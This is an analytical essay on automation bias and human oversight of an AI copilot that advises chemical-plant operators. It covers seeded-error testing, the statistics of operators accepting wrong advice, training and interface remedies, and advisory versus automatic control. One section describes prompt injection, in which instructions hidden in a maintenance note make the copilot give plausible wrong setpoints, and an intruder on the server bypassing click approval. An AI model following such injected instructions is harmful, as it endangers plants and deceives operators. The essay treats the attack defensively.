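Airports solved a similar shortage of test cases by showing security officers fake threats. Real bombs and guns are so rare in baggage that an airport could wait years to learn whether an officer would notice one. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes the system that many countries require. Software projects a stored X-ray image of a weapon onto the image of a real passenger's bag, records whether the officer reports it, and gives feedback. At many airports, EU rules require officers who fall below a minimum detection rate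 to take remedial training and pass a test before screening again.

Officers at the airport in that study detected 88 percent of the projected threats. Fifty-one of them rated 600 of the images and judged that 34 percent looked flawed or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. For threats projected onto loose items in a tray, the share was 65 percent. If officers learn to recognise fakes, the detection rate will overstate how well they find real weapons.

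Operators will also soon learn to spot seeded wrong recommendations if these look different from real ones, for example if the copilot normally suggests whole degrees and the fake is 183.7 °C. The best source of wrong recommendations is probably the copilot's own past mistakes, replayed with the plant data from that day, as long as something in the data, such as a second thermometer reading, shows the error.

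An operator who accepts a false setpoint and types it into the live console changes the plant, whereas an airport officer who misses a projected image of a gun does no harm. Seeding false recommendations therefore belongs in a training simulator, or in a shadow system that shows operators live or recorded data but has no connection to the controls.

The test also has to include plenty of correct recommendations. Otherwise, an operator who rejects everything would stop every seeded error and get a perfect score.

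### How many seeded errors a test needs

Suppose a plant wants to show that a_w is below 10 percent, the level at which a human response could receive the conventional credit in a safety calculation. If an operator's true a_w were 10 percent, the chance of stopping n seeded errors in a row would be 0.9ⁿ, which is 5.2 percent for 28 errors and 4.7 percent for 29. An operator who stops all 29 has therefore shown, at 95 percent confidence, that a_w is below 10 percent.

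| To show that a_w is below | Errors needed if the operator accepts none |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The 10 percent claim requires 46 seeded errors if the operator accepts one wrong recommendation and 61 if the operator accepts two. The plant has to choose the number in advance and can't keep testing until the result looks good.

The test is hard to pass even for operators whose true a_w is within the permitted level. An operator with a true a_w of 5 percent, half the permitted level, has a 23 percent chance of stopping all 29. With a true a_w of 1 percent, the chance is 75 percent.

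A plant could pool results, for example by giving ten operators about three seeded errors each. The pooled results can be used to estimate the crew's average performance, but not each operator's. In Skitka's flying experiment, some students followed every wrong prompt and one followed none, so a crew with a good average could include an operator who stops almost no errors.

The number also applies to only one kind of error. Twenty-nine tests with obvious errors don't show whether operators would catch errors caused by drifted sensors, so a plant worried about four kinds of wrong advice would need 116 tests to make the claim for each. Becker and colleagues found a similar limit on the benefit of practice. When every extra trial contained the same letter, people got better at finding that letter but not the other one.

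### Why rare errors are harder to catch

A plant could get its 29 results in about seven shifts by making a tenth of the test recommendations wrong, assuming forty recommendations a shift. But if only 1 percent of the copilot's real advice is wrong, operators in the test see errors ten times as often as they do in normal work, and people find common things more easily than rare ones.

Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people's miss rate in an artificial baggage task quadrupled when the share of bags with a target was reduced from 50 to 1 percent. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and decide sooner that no target is present. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

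Combining several people's judgements doesn't necessarily help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. When students knew that 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, they missed 51.1 percent of the cancerous cells on average. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because each voter was slightly more likely to miss a cancerous cell than to identify it.

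These are visual tasks, and judging a setpoint is different enough that the size of the effect may not carry over. The AutoCAMS experiments are some evidence against a strong effect, since people followed a wrong diagnosis about as often after 5 correct ones as after 20. But an operator might see a hundred or a thousand good recommendations between errors, far more than in those experiments.

To keep errors as rare as in real work, a plant would have to spread its 29 seeded errors across about 2,900 recommendations, or 73 shifts' worth. That is impractical in a training simulator but perhaps possible in a shadow system. A plant that uses a faster test should treat the result as an optimistic estimate.

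Seeding can also change the behaviour it measures. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images and get feedback on some of them. In every group, 20 percent of the images without feedback showed cancerous cells. People missed fewer of these when half of the feedback images were cancerous than when only 20 percent were. An operator who regularly meets seeded errors may therefore become more suspicious of real advice. That is welcome, but the measured a_w would then apply only while the seeding continues. Seeding may also lead operators to reject more good advice, which is the equivalent of a false alarm in visual search. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that bursts of frequent targets raised false alarms in earlier research, although Becker and colleagues found no increase.

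Announcing the test also makes operators look better at catching errors than they are in normal work. Becker and colleagues cite research in which people found more targets when they knew a camera was recording them. An operator in an announced drill is rested, has no pumps to attend to and knows that something will be wrong. One compromise is to tell operators that seeded errors will appear in some shadow sessions during the year, but not which ones.

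### How overrides change over months

Operators can override less advice without getting better at telling right advice from wrong. Suppose a plant's operators accept 85 percent of right advice and 30 percent of wrong advice in the first quarter, and 97 percent and 63 percent a year later. If 1 percent of the advice is wrong throughout, overall acceptance rises from 84 to 97 percent. Their d′, which measures how well they tell right advice from wrong, is about 1.6 in both periods, but they now accept about twice as much of the wrong advice. Management may misread the higher acceptance rate as a sign that operators have learned to trust a good system.

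The longest record of how people respond to algorithmic advice comes from courts, where the advice lost influence over time. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied judges in Virginia who received a score predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. The system recommended an alternative to jail or prison for people with low scores, and judges followed this recommendation in 45 to 50 percent of cases in the early years and in 35 to 40 percent later. Judges may have paid more attention to the tool when it was new and training sessions reminded them of it, or they may have tried it and not found it useful.

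Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take this decline as reassurance that such tools aren't causing automation bias in court. That seems fair for judges, who have time, strong views and goals other than predicting crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe a field trial in which judges followed another tool's recommendations 70 percent of the time, far below the rates that worry plant owners.

Operators in process plants stopped using earlier advanced controllers, switching them off within a few years. Software practitioners have moved the other way, with a third saying they had become less careful about permission requests. A plant therefore can't assume that either trend will apply to its copilot. It needs to repeat the seeded tests every few months and note when engineers retrain the model, since a better model should raise acceptance even if operators check just as carefully.

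A plant can also benefit from tracking why operators override recommendations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research by Angelova and colleagues on 62 judges who could override an algorithm. The judges whose overrides beat the algorithm were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances. Those who did worse tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which predicted misconduct poorly. A plant could similarly find that one operator overrides because of instrument faults and another because of a dislike of large moves.

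### Patterns that should raise concern

Even without seeded tests, a plant can check whether acceptance varies when it should, most clearly when the model's known accuracy changes. Suppose engineers know that 1 percent of the copilot's advice is wrong in steady running and 10 percent is wrong during startup, and operators accept 97 percent in both. In steady running, the 3 percent they reject could include all the wrong advice. During startup, it could include at most 30 percent of the wrong advice, so operators must be accepting at least 70 percent of it.

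An acceptance rate that stays the same between a quiet hour and an alarm flood is another warning sign. An operator with no time to check should leave more advice to expire. If the rate and the decision times don't change, the operator probably wasn't checking much in the quiet hour either. Counting acceptances also doesn't measure the size of the errors. Rosbach and colleagues gave participants a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Wrong advice overturned correct answers 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 points without it.

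Acceptance should also vary with the stakes. If operators accept a change that brings the reactor within a degree of its temperature limit as often and as quickly as they accept a small fuel adjustment, they are probably not weighing the consequences. Differences between shifts are harder to interpret. A night crew may accept more because it is tired, or because nights are steadier and the advice is better. If every crew has nearly the same very high rate despite differences in experience and conditions, the plant may have an unwritten rule to accept every recommendation.

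None of these patterns proves that operators have stopped checking. The copilot may be equally accurate in all conditions, or the plant may have told operators to follow it and rely on hard limits instead of checking. But the patterns are easy to look for, and engineers can use them to decide where to seed errors first.

Operators can't easily see such patterns from the console. Gaube and colleagues distinguish people who oversee single outputs in real time from people who review a system's behaviour over days or weeks. The second job suits a process engineer. They also warn about productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance. If a manager sets a target of 95 percent acceptance, operators can meet it by approving advice they would otherwise have questioned, which makes the rate an even poorer measure of their judgement.

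## What makes people catch more wrong advice

If a plant measures a_w and finds that its operators accept most of the wrong advice, the human check does little good unless the plant can lower that share. Telling people to verify each recommendation and adding a second person are common-sense remedies, but they made little or no difference in the flying experiments. Other measures have worked better, though often for only one kind of error, and some may also lead people to reject good advice.

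### Letting trainees see the aid fail

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested whether people check an aid more carefully if it fails during their training. They used an earlier version of the AutoCAMS spacecraft simulation with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The aid raised an alarm, named the fault and listed steps for the students to carry out by hand.

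The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, it gave no alarm for two of the ten practice faults in training, and the experimenters made sure these students knew about both misses. The other half saw it handle all ten correctly. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes and faced 14 faults. The aid gave no alarm for the 10th and 13th, and it misdiagnosed the 14th.

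| | Only warned | Met missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid showed no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Missed the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |

The training made a large difference to the first omission error, although each percentage comes from only about ten people. By the second missed alarm the groups were nearly equal, probably because the untrained group had learned the same lesson from the first one.

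None of this helped with the wrong diagnosis, which 74 percent of the students followed, with almost no difference between the groups. By then, everyone had been through at least two missed alarms, including one on the previous fault.

The benefit was so specific because operators catch missed alarms by watching the gauges while the aid shows nothing, but catch wrong diagnoses by opening particular readings after the aid displays a diagnosis. The missed alarms gave students a reason to watch the gauges but not to check diagnoses, since every diagnosis they saw in training was correct. Both groups opened only about 60 percent of the readings they needed to check a diagnosis.

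Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite result. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't watch the gauges more closely when the aid showed no fault.

People seem to judge each function of an aid separately. This is sensible, because an unreliable alarm is no reason to ignore a reliable diagnosis. But an operator who has seen the copilot miss a leaking heat exchanger may not have learned to doubt the setpoints it recommends, so training has to include every kind of failure that plant managers are worried about.

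The benefit did extend to commission errors when the earlier and later failures were of the same kind. In the second AutoCAMS experiment, first reported in *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), one early wrong diagnosis cut the share of people who followed a later one from 20 to 5 percent. *Misuse of automation* explains this with two feedback loops. Each correct recommendation builds trust, and people who skip a check without harm are more likely to skip the next one. A failure reduces trust and makes people less likely to skip checks.

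Neither experiment tested whether the benefit survives months of good advice, or whether these students also rejected more correct diagnoses.

### Explanations that persuade

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), an early large test, found that explanations could make an AI's bad advice more convincing. Operators often want explanations, and a plant might expect them to expose bad advice. In the test, online workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test, with about 100 people in each condition. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the logic questions.

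Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted phrases for the reviews and a short argument written by an expert for the logic questions. The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. On beer reviews, people were right 88 percent of the time with explanations and 89 percent with only the answer and confidence score.

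On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations led people to accept more of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Book reviews were an exception, possibly because most people could see the AI's mistakes there without help.

The researchers also tried showing people the argument for the AI's second-best answer whenever its confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final accuracy didn't improve. People can doubt an answer without knowing a better one, and the second argument didn't appear when the AI was confidently wrong.

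In five later studies with 731 participants, cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes this as a trade-off in which people check the AI's answer when doing so is easier or more worthwhile than trusting it.

By this account, a copilot that justifies 184 °C with a predicted gain in yield does little to help the operator catch a mistake, because checking the prediction means redoing the calculation. Showing a second thermometer's reading next to the recommendation would help more, because the operator can check it at a glance. By the same reasoning, people would check more when they have more to lose, which is one reason to expect operators to catch more wrong advice than online workers do.

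### Showing what the automation is doing

In control room design, "transparency" means displaying what an automated system is doing and why. It is one of the few measures that researchers have tested on professional operators. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three studies in which licensed crews operated a full-scope nuclear simulator.

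In the first two studies, crews performed better with displays that showed the activity of automation attached to individual components, such as controllers and the interlocks that block unsafe actions. In the third, the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays, and the benefit didn't appear again. A copilot that weighs conditions across the plant before recommending a setpoint is probably closer to the third case. The studies also measured how well crews ran the plant, so they don't show how much wrong advice a crew would stop.

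The general evidence for transparency is uneven too. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) reviewed tests of a prominent model, developed for military decision aids, for designing transparency displays. More transparency improved performance as the model predicted in only some tests, and it had little or no effect on people's awareness of the situation. The displays also differed so much between studies that it was unclear whether the studies were all testing the same idea.

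### Making people decide first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and the rule that a doctor must name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. In a plant, an operator might have to enter their own setpoint before seeing the copilot's.

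*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three such steps on 199 online participants. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. The task was to look at a picture of a meal, find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. The results for the three steps did not differ significantly, so they are combined here.

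| Choosing which ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice with an explanation | Advice with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when the AI was wrong | no advice | 64% | 48% |
| Right, across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing steps cut a_w, the share of wrong advice that people followed, from 64 to 48 percent. Even with these steps, people did much worse on the questions where the AI was wrong than people who had no AI.

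Total accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the forcing steps also made people do worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that in those cases people chose the right ingredient about 72 percent of the time with an explanation and about 67 percent with a forcing step. That gap could be chance. If it is real, forcing steps look much less worthwhile for an accurate copilot. If 100 out of 10,000 recommendations were wrong, the same percentage changes would stop another 16 wrong ones but make operators reject about 500 more right ones.

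Participants rated the systems with forcing steps as more complex than explanations alone (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale), but did not like or trust them significantly less. The more people liked and trusted a system, the worse they tended to do when its advice was wrong. A plant that chooses the interface its operators prefer may therefore pick one that lets more errors through. But it can't ignore their preferences, because operators have switched off advanced controllers that annoyed them.

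Operators also need time to work out a setpoint before seeing each recommendation. At one minute each, forty recommendations would add 40 minutes to a shift. An operator in a hurry could enter the current setpoint every time and learn nothing from the exercise.

Forcing steps don't always work. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, and they did especially little for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

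### Who is deciding

Some groups follow wrong advice less often than others. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation that they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

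Cadets switched to a wrong answer the AI recommended in 3.9 percent of the easier trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These percentages understate the problem because the AI was right in many of those trials. When Kahn and colleagues counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the figures were 8.3 and 18.2 percent. Even these are lower than a_w would be, because they leave out people who had already chosen the wrong answer before the AI recommended it.

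The cadets failed to follow correct advice about as often as the public did (44.4 percent of trials against 45.1 percent), so they did not catch more wrong advice by rejecting more advice overall. This measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

West Point teaches its cadets about AI and high-stakes decisions, so training may explain the result. But the cadets weren't randomly assigned to West Point. They got 77 percent correct in practice rounds, compared with 52 percent for the public, and they took the survey three years later. The adjusted figures allow for practice scores but can't remove every difference between the groups.

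Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, while the public hardly reacted. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust, but chance determined whether each recommendation was correct, so the description didn't help cadets spot the wrong ones. A plant that tells its operators how thoroughly it has tested the copilot may likewise make them accept more of both good and bad advice.

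Professional experience also seems to help. Rosbach and colleagues tested pathology professionals and found that those with more years in the field moved less towards the AI's estimate. Participants who felt more confident while using the AI moved further towards it, so an operator's confidence in a decision made with AI is a poor sign that the decision is sound.

### More time to decide

The ten-second countdown in Rosbach and colleagues' study did not change how often wrong advice overturned a correct answer, but it made the resulting errors larger, probably because people relied on the AI more. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI's estimate and 1 means adopting it completely, they averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it.

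The AI also helped most when time was short. It reduced the average error from 15.3 to 12.2 percentage points with the countdown and from 13.6 to 11.7 without it. Hurried operators may therefore gain the most from a copilot in ordinary use, but also make the largest errors when its advice is wrong.

Results from other studies conflict on whether time pressure makes people rely on automation more or less. In a hospital or control room, the pressure also usually comes from the workload rather than an on-screen clock. So the experiment is decent evidence that extra time makes errors smaller, but it recorded too few errors to give more than weak evidence that extra time doesn't make them less frequent.

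### Fewer decisions, and a filter in front of them

Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, but no one has shown that people catch more errors when they make fewer, larger decisions. *AI Watchdog* cites related research in which people got better at verifying and steering an AI's data analysis when the AI broke the task into goals and assumptions they could edit. If a copilot's plan included the assumption that the reactor is now at 180 °C, an operator would at least have a specific claim to test.

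An automated filter reduces the harm from wrong advice without making people any better at catching it. Suppose 100 of 10,000 recommendations are wrong, and a filter stops 89 percent of the wrong ones, as Anthropic's classifier did with dangerous commands, so that 11 reach the operator. An operator who accepts all 11 still causes far less harm than Operator Y, who lets through 86 without a filter.

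However, the operator's own catch rate would probably fall. About one in 900 recommendations would now be wrong, and people find rare errors harder to spot. The remaining errors may also be the hardest to spot, as they were for Anthropic's testers. A filter can also wrongly block good advice.

### Evidence from plant operators

Of these measures, only transparency has had a substantial test with licensed operators, and that test didn't measure a_w. The training experiments used a process-control task, but the participants were students. The evidence on explanations and forcing steps comes mainly from online workers, and the evidence on plans and filters comes from software.

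Studies of AI advice in process control have had the same limits. Amazu and colleagues tested mostly students. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory have developed an operator support system for nuclear plants that diagnoses faults and recommends actions without carrying them out. *Nuclear reactor crew evaluation of a computerized operator support system HMI* describes a trial of its interface with two licensed three-person crews.

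Two crews can find many faults in a display, but they are too few to show that a measure lowers a_w. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in a_w from 40 to 20 percent, a study needs roughly 80 wrong recommendations with the measure and 80 without it. Six operators would each have to face about 27 wrong recommendations, and after the first few they would be watching for more.

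## What advisory-only status still changes when nearly all advice is accepted

No study has shown how to get plant operators to catch most wrong advice, so a plant that keeps its AI system advisory should know what it would still gain if they caught none. Some of the protections people claim for advisory-only status don't depend on the operator's judgement.

Gaube and colleagues describe three ways human oversight can reduce harm. People can take over when the AI fails, detect its errors, or combine their own judgement with its output to do better than either would alone. An operator who accepts every recommendation can only take over, and only if they can still run the plant without the AI.

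### The same model in three systems

Suppose three plants use the same model. At the first, operators type each recommended setpoint into the console. At the second, they click "approve" and the software writes the setpoint. At the third, the software writes a new setpoint every few seconds, but the plant's control system rejects any value outside fixed limits. Operators at the first two plants accept every recommendation. This is a fair assumption even when they type the setpoints, because people in the AutoCAMS experiment who carried out the advice by hand were no better at stopping errors.

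| Claimed protection | By hand | One click | Automatic within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slow pace limits the number of wrong actions | Yes | Yes, unless operators can approve in batches | Only if engineers also limit the rate of change |
| Nothing changes while the operator is away | Yes | Yes, if old advice expires | No |
| Nothing changes if the model stops working | Yes | Yes | Depends on the fallback |
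| An intruder in the AI system can't write to the controllers | Yes | Only if the control system itself verifies the click | No, but the limits still apply |
| The operator keeps practising manual control | Partly | Hardly | Only in scheduled sessions |
| The operator can stop following the model at once | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a working off switch |

Most of these answers come with conditions.

### How many wrong actions before the laboratory finds out

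In this invented example, a chemical plant adds 15 parts per million (ppm) of an inhibitor to a liquid that could otherwise react with itself in the storage tank. The copilot recommends a dose every 15 minutes. A technician takes a sample every four hours, and the laboratory needs two hours to analyse it.

The model then begins to drift, becoming less accurate because conditions no longer match its training data. CISA lists changes to the production process as one cause. If the drift starts just after a sample is taken, it won't show up in a result for six hours.

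wrong actions = (time until the next sample + analysis time) / time between actions

If a model is wrong for six hours and makes a recommendation every 15 minutes, an operator who accepts everything carries out 24 wrong recommendations. If the same model acts by itself every five seconds, it issues 4,320 wrong instructions, or 180 times as many.

The count can exaggerate the benefit of a slow pace. If the drifted model always recommends 14.5 ppm, the operator lowers the dose once and the other 23 recommendations change nothing. The automatic system also lowers it once, and both plants then underdose the liquid by 0.5 ppm for about six hours.

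Pace matters much more if the errors accumulate. Suppose the model instead recommends cutting the current dose by 0.1 ppm each time, and some plants enforce a hard minimum dose of 14 ppm.

| | Wrong instructions | Instructions that changed the dose | Dose after six hours | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, no limit | 24 | 24 | 12.6 ppm | 1.25 ppm |
| By hand, 14 ppm limit | 24 | 10 | 14.0 ppm | 0.8 ppm |
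| Automatic, no limit | 4,320 | 150 | 0 ppm | 14.7 ppm |
| Automatic, 14 ppm limit | 4,320 | 10 | 14.0 ppm | 1.0 ppm |

Without a limit, the automatic system stops dosing after twelve and a half minutes, so the operator's slow pace prevents most of the harm even if the operator uses no judgement. But the automatic system with a limit does better than the operator without one, even though it issues 180 times as many wrong instructions. Engineers could also slow the automatic system to the operator's pace by limiting dose changes to 0.1 ppm every 15 minutes.

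Faster laboratory results help the slow system far more than the fast one. With hourly samples and a half-hour analysis, the operator makes 6 wrong changes instead of 24, and the dose falls only to 14.4 ppm. The automatic system without a limit would still have stopped dosing more than an hour before the result arrived.

A slow pace also gives a less compliant operator more chances to catch the fault. If Operator Y, who accepts 86.4 percent of wrong advice, judged each of the 24 recommendations independently, the chance of refusing at least one would be 97 percent. But the recommendations look alike and rest on the same evidence, so an operator who sees nothing wrong with one will probably see nothing wrong with the next. Refusing one delays the fall in dose by only 15 minutes unless the operator works out that the model is at fault. The fault may be easier to catch at the shift change, when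 somebody who hasn't watched each small step sees a dose of 12.6 ppm and asks why it is so low.

### When the operator leaves or the model stops

Under both advisory systems, advice takes effect only if the operator acts, so none takes effect when the operator is absent. If the model fails silent, meaning it stops producing output, the ordinary controllers keep holding the last setpoint.

With an approve button, this protection can end when the operator comes back. If four recommendations are waiting, an operator who accepts everything will approve all four, even if one is an hour old. The software therefore must withdraw advice once it is out of date.

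An automatic system keeps acting while the operator is away, and engineers have to decide in advance what happens when the model stops. CISA asks for a failsafe that returns the process to conventional automation or manual control. A common trigger is a watchdog timer, which switches the model out if no fresh signal arrives within a set time.

However, leaving the setpoint alone isn't always safe. If a reaction is about to run away and the operator is absent, the copilot's recommendation to cut the feed expires unused, whereas an automatic system would have cut it. An operator who relies on the copilot can also misread a screen with no recommendations, because it looks the same whether the plant is running well or the software has crashed. Showing when the model last completed a calculation would help operators tell the difference.

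### An intruder who controls the advice

CISA warns that attackers can manipulate an AI system's data, model or software to produce wrong outputs or get around its safeguards. If the system uses a language model, attackers may be able to do this without breaking in, by hiding instructions in text the model reads, such as a plant maintenance note. This is called prompt injection.

If operators carry out advice by hand, the AI system needs no connection that could change a controller. CISA encourages plants to push data out of the control network to the AI system without giving it lasting access to that network. An intruder who takes over the model then can't rewrite control logic, silence alarms or change fifty setpoints at once. This protection comes from the network's design, so it works equally well when the operator accepts every recommendation.

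The intruder can still choose the advice. In the dosing example, they could choose all 24 recommendations made over six hours, and the operator would enter them. But the intruder could act only at the operator's pace, within the control system's entry limits, and on the setpoints that the copilot normally advises on. Deliberately misleading advice is probably harder to catch than an accidental error, because the intruder can make it plausible and write a convincing reason for it.

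One-click approval removes much of this protection. If the code that waits for the click runs on the AI system's server, an intruder on that server can bypass the approval and write to the controllers. Engineers can reduce the risk by having the control system verify each approval separately. In the automatic system, the intruder can write to the controllers directly but can't exceed the fixed limits, as long as those limits are set in equipment the AI system can't change. Limits set in the AI software don't stop someone who controls that software.

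### Staying in practice and being able to stop

Carrying out advice by hand keeps some skills in use, as the first AutoCAMS experiment suggested. But an operator who types in every recommended value practises entering setpoints and seeing how the plant responds, without practising how to choose the setpoints. The operator will need the skill of choosing them more when the copilot fails during an upset. A plant can preserve that skill with regular shifts or simulator sessions without the copilot, whether the system is advisory or automatic.

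The operator can also stop following the model because of how the plant behaves, even without having checked the advice in advance. Someone who never questions a recommendation in steady running may still stop when the reactor temperature climbs and alarms sound. If they enter the setpoints by hand, they only have to stop typing, and the plant stays on setpoints they entered themselves. An operator who switches off an automatic system takes over a plant that the software may have adjusted hundreds of times in the past hour, and may first have to find out what state it is in.

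Stopping doesn't undo the harm already done. In the dosing example, the dose stays too low until someone raises it, and the tank already holds six hours' worth of underdosed liquid. Someone also has to notice a problem before stopping, and a drifting model that lowers the dose by 0.1 ppm at a time may set off no alarm before the laboratory result arrives.

### How a human check can leave a plant less safe

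The comparison so far has assumed that the plant takes the same precautions in all three systems, which critics of human oversight doubt. An engineer whose software acts by itself must set limits, test what happens when a sensor fails and plan a fallback, but one whose software only advises can point to the operator instead. If operators accept everything, any extra errors from lighter testing reach the plant. In the dosing table, advice without a limit ended 1.4 ppm lower than automatic control with one, which shows how large the effect of looser limits can be.

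In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Green argued that the policies create a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt flawed algorithms and lets agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for them. His evidence comes from courts, welfare offices and similar bodies and doesn't show that plants behave this way, but a plant that claims a safety credit for an untested operator makes the same mistake of assuming that human oversight works.

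Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how a human operator with little real control can absorb the blame for an accident, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Operators who took the light to mean that the valve was closed made the accident worse, and early accounts put much of the blame on them.

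Advisory-only status makes this kind of blame easy to assign, because the log records every wrong setpoint under an operator's name. But Tan points out that a recorded acceptance gives a result authority without showing that it is correct. The log therefore can't show whether the operator could have known the setpoint was wrong.

### Replies to the critics

A plant can have both hard limits and an operator. In the dosing table, advice carried out by hand with a 14 ppm limit had the smallest average shortfall, and JFE's blast furnace, which has stop conditions, is a real example of the combination. Advisory systems therefore don't need looser limits, but many still might have them. The precautions Google took when it let AI control its cooling systems directly are some evidence that engineers take more care once operators no longer carry out the changes.

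Limits also cover only the hazards that somebody foresaw. If a new raw material needs 18 ppm of inhibitor, a system that never goes below 14 ppm can still add dangerously little. An operator who notices that the liquid is warmer than usual can stop and call for a sample, even after accepting every recommendation that morning. This is a good reason to keep a person in charge of the plant, but a weaker reason to make that person approve each setpoint, because they could also watch over an automatic system.

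Tan describes an approach by Bloomfield and Rushby that relies less on the operator. If engineers can't be very confident in one component, such as a machine-learning model, they can add a simpler guard that they are confident in to check the model's output during operation. In the dosing example, the guard could be the 14 ppm limit plus an inhibitor-line meter that doesn't feed the model. Such a guard can sit between the model and either the operator or the valve.

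Operators may also deserve some blame. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish operators who never look at readily available evidence against the advice from those who know of it and follow the advice anyway. They associate not looking with negligence. They describe following the advice despite the evidence as deference to the machine, which they say interferes with the operator's duty to use their own judgement when the stakes are high. Their examples include the deaths of three allied aircrew in the 2003 Iraq war, when US Patriot missile crews accepted the system's identification of threats although they had seen that some of its displays were wrong.

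Jovchevski and colleagues don't count an error as automation bias if there was no contrary evidence to consult, and they say an unreasonable workload can also exclude an error. By this standard, the operator with the drifted thermometer isn't negligent if every available reading agreed with the copilot. The operator at the water works might be negligent if they had time to test a sample but cut the chlorine dose without testing one. If that operator was also answering an alarm flood, the fault lies more with whoever decided that one person could do both jobs.

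The distinction is harder to apply to the AutoCAMS participants who opened every necessary reading and still missed the contradiction. They looked at the evidence, so they weren't negligent in the ordinary sense, but most of those questioned afterwards couldn't report it correctly, so they didn't knowingly defer to the aid either. An investigator with only these two categories will probably misclassify such an operator.

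Green proposes that an agency should have to show, before using an algorithm, that it is suitable for the task and that people can actually oversee it in the proposed way. In a plant, this would mean measuring how much wrong advice operators accept before claiming that their approval reduces risk. A plant that can't meet that standard can still use the copilot, but should set the copilot's limits as though the operator will approve everything.

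### A credit score that counted as a decision

Courts and regulators also have to decide when to treat a system's output as more than advice, and they don't all consider the same facts. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) looked at how people used the advice.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked how the agency had calculated her score, it gave only a broad outline, citing trade secrets. It also said that it merely supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

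EU data protection law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023, C-634/21), the CJEU ruled that calculating a credit score is itself such a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. The referring German court had found that banks refused consumer loans in almost all cases when the score was low. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, emphasises that the ruling depended on this factual finding.

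The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its scoring, and the bank couldn't because it generally lacked the information. A plant can have a similar gap if the operator is responsible for a setpoint but only the supplier knows how the model calculated it.

SCHUFA is only an analogy for process control, because the law protects people from decisions about them and a reactor setpoint isn't a decision about a person. It is still useful because the court didn't treat the possibility that a bank employee might disregard a score as decisive. But 97 percent acceptance doesn't by itself show that operators draw strongly on the copilot, since they might have made most of the recommended changes anyway. Hiding some recommendations at random, as described earlier, would show how much they depend on it.

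The same law could also apply directly to a plant if software scored each operator's performance on seeded errors and automatically barred those with low scores from certain shifts. The software would be evaluating performance at work, which is one of the law's examples of profiling.

### The FDA's question about time

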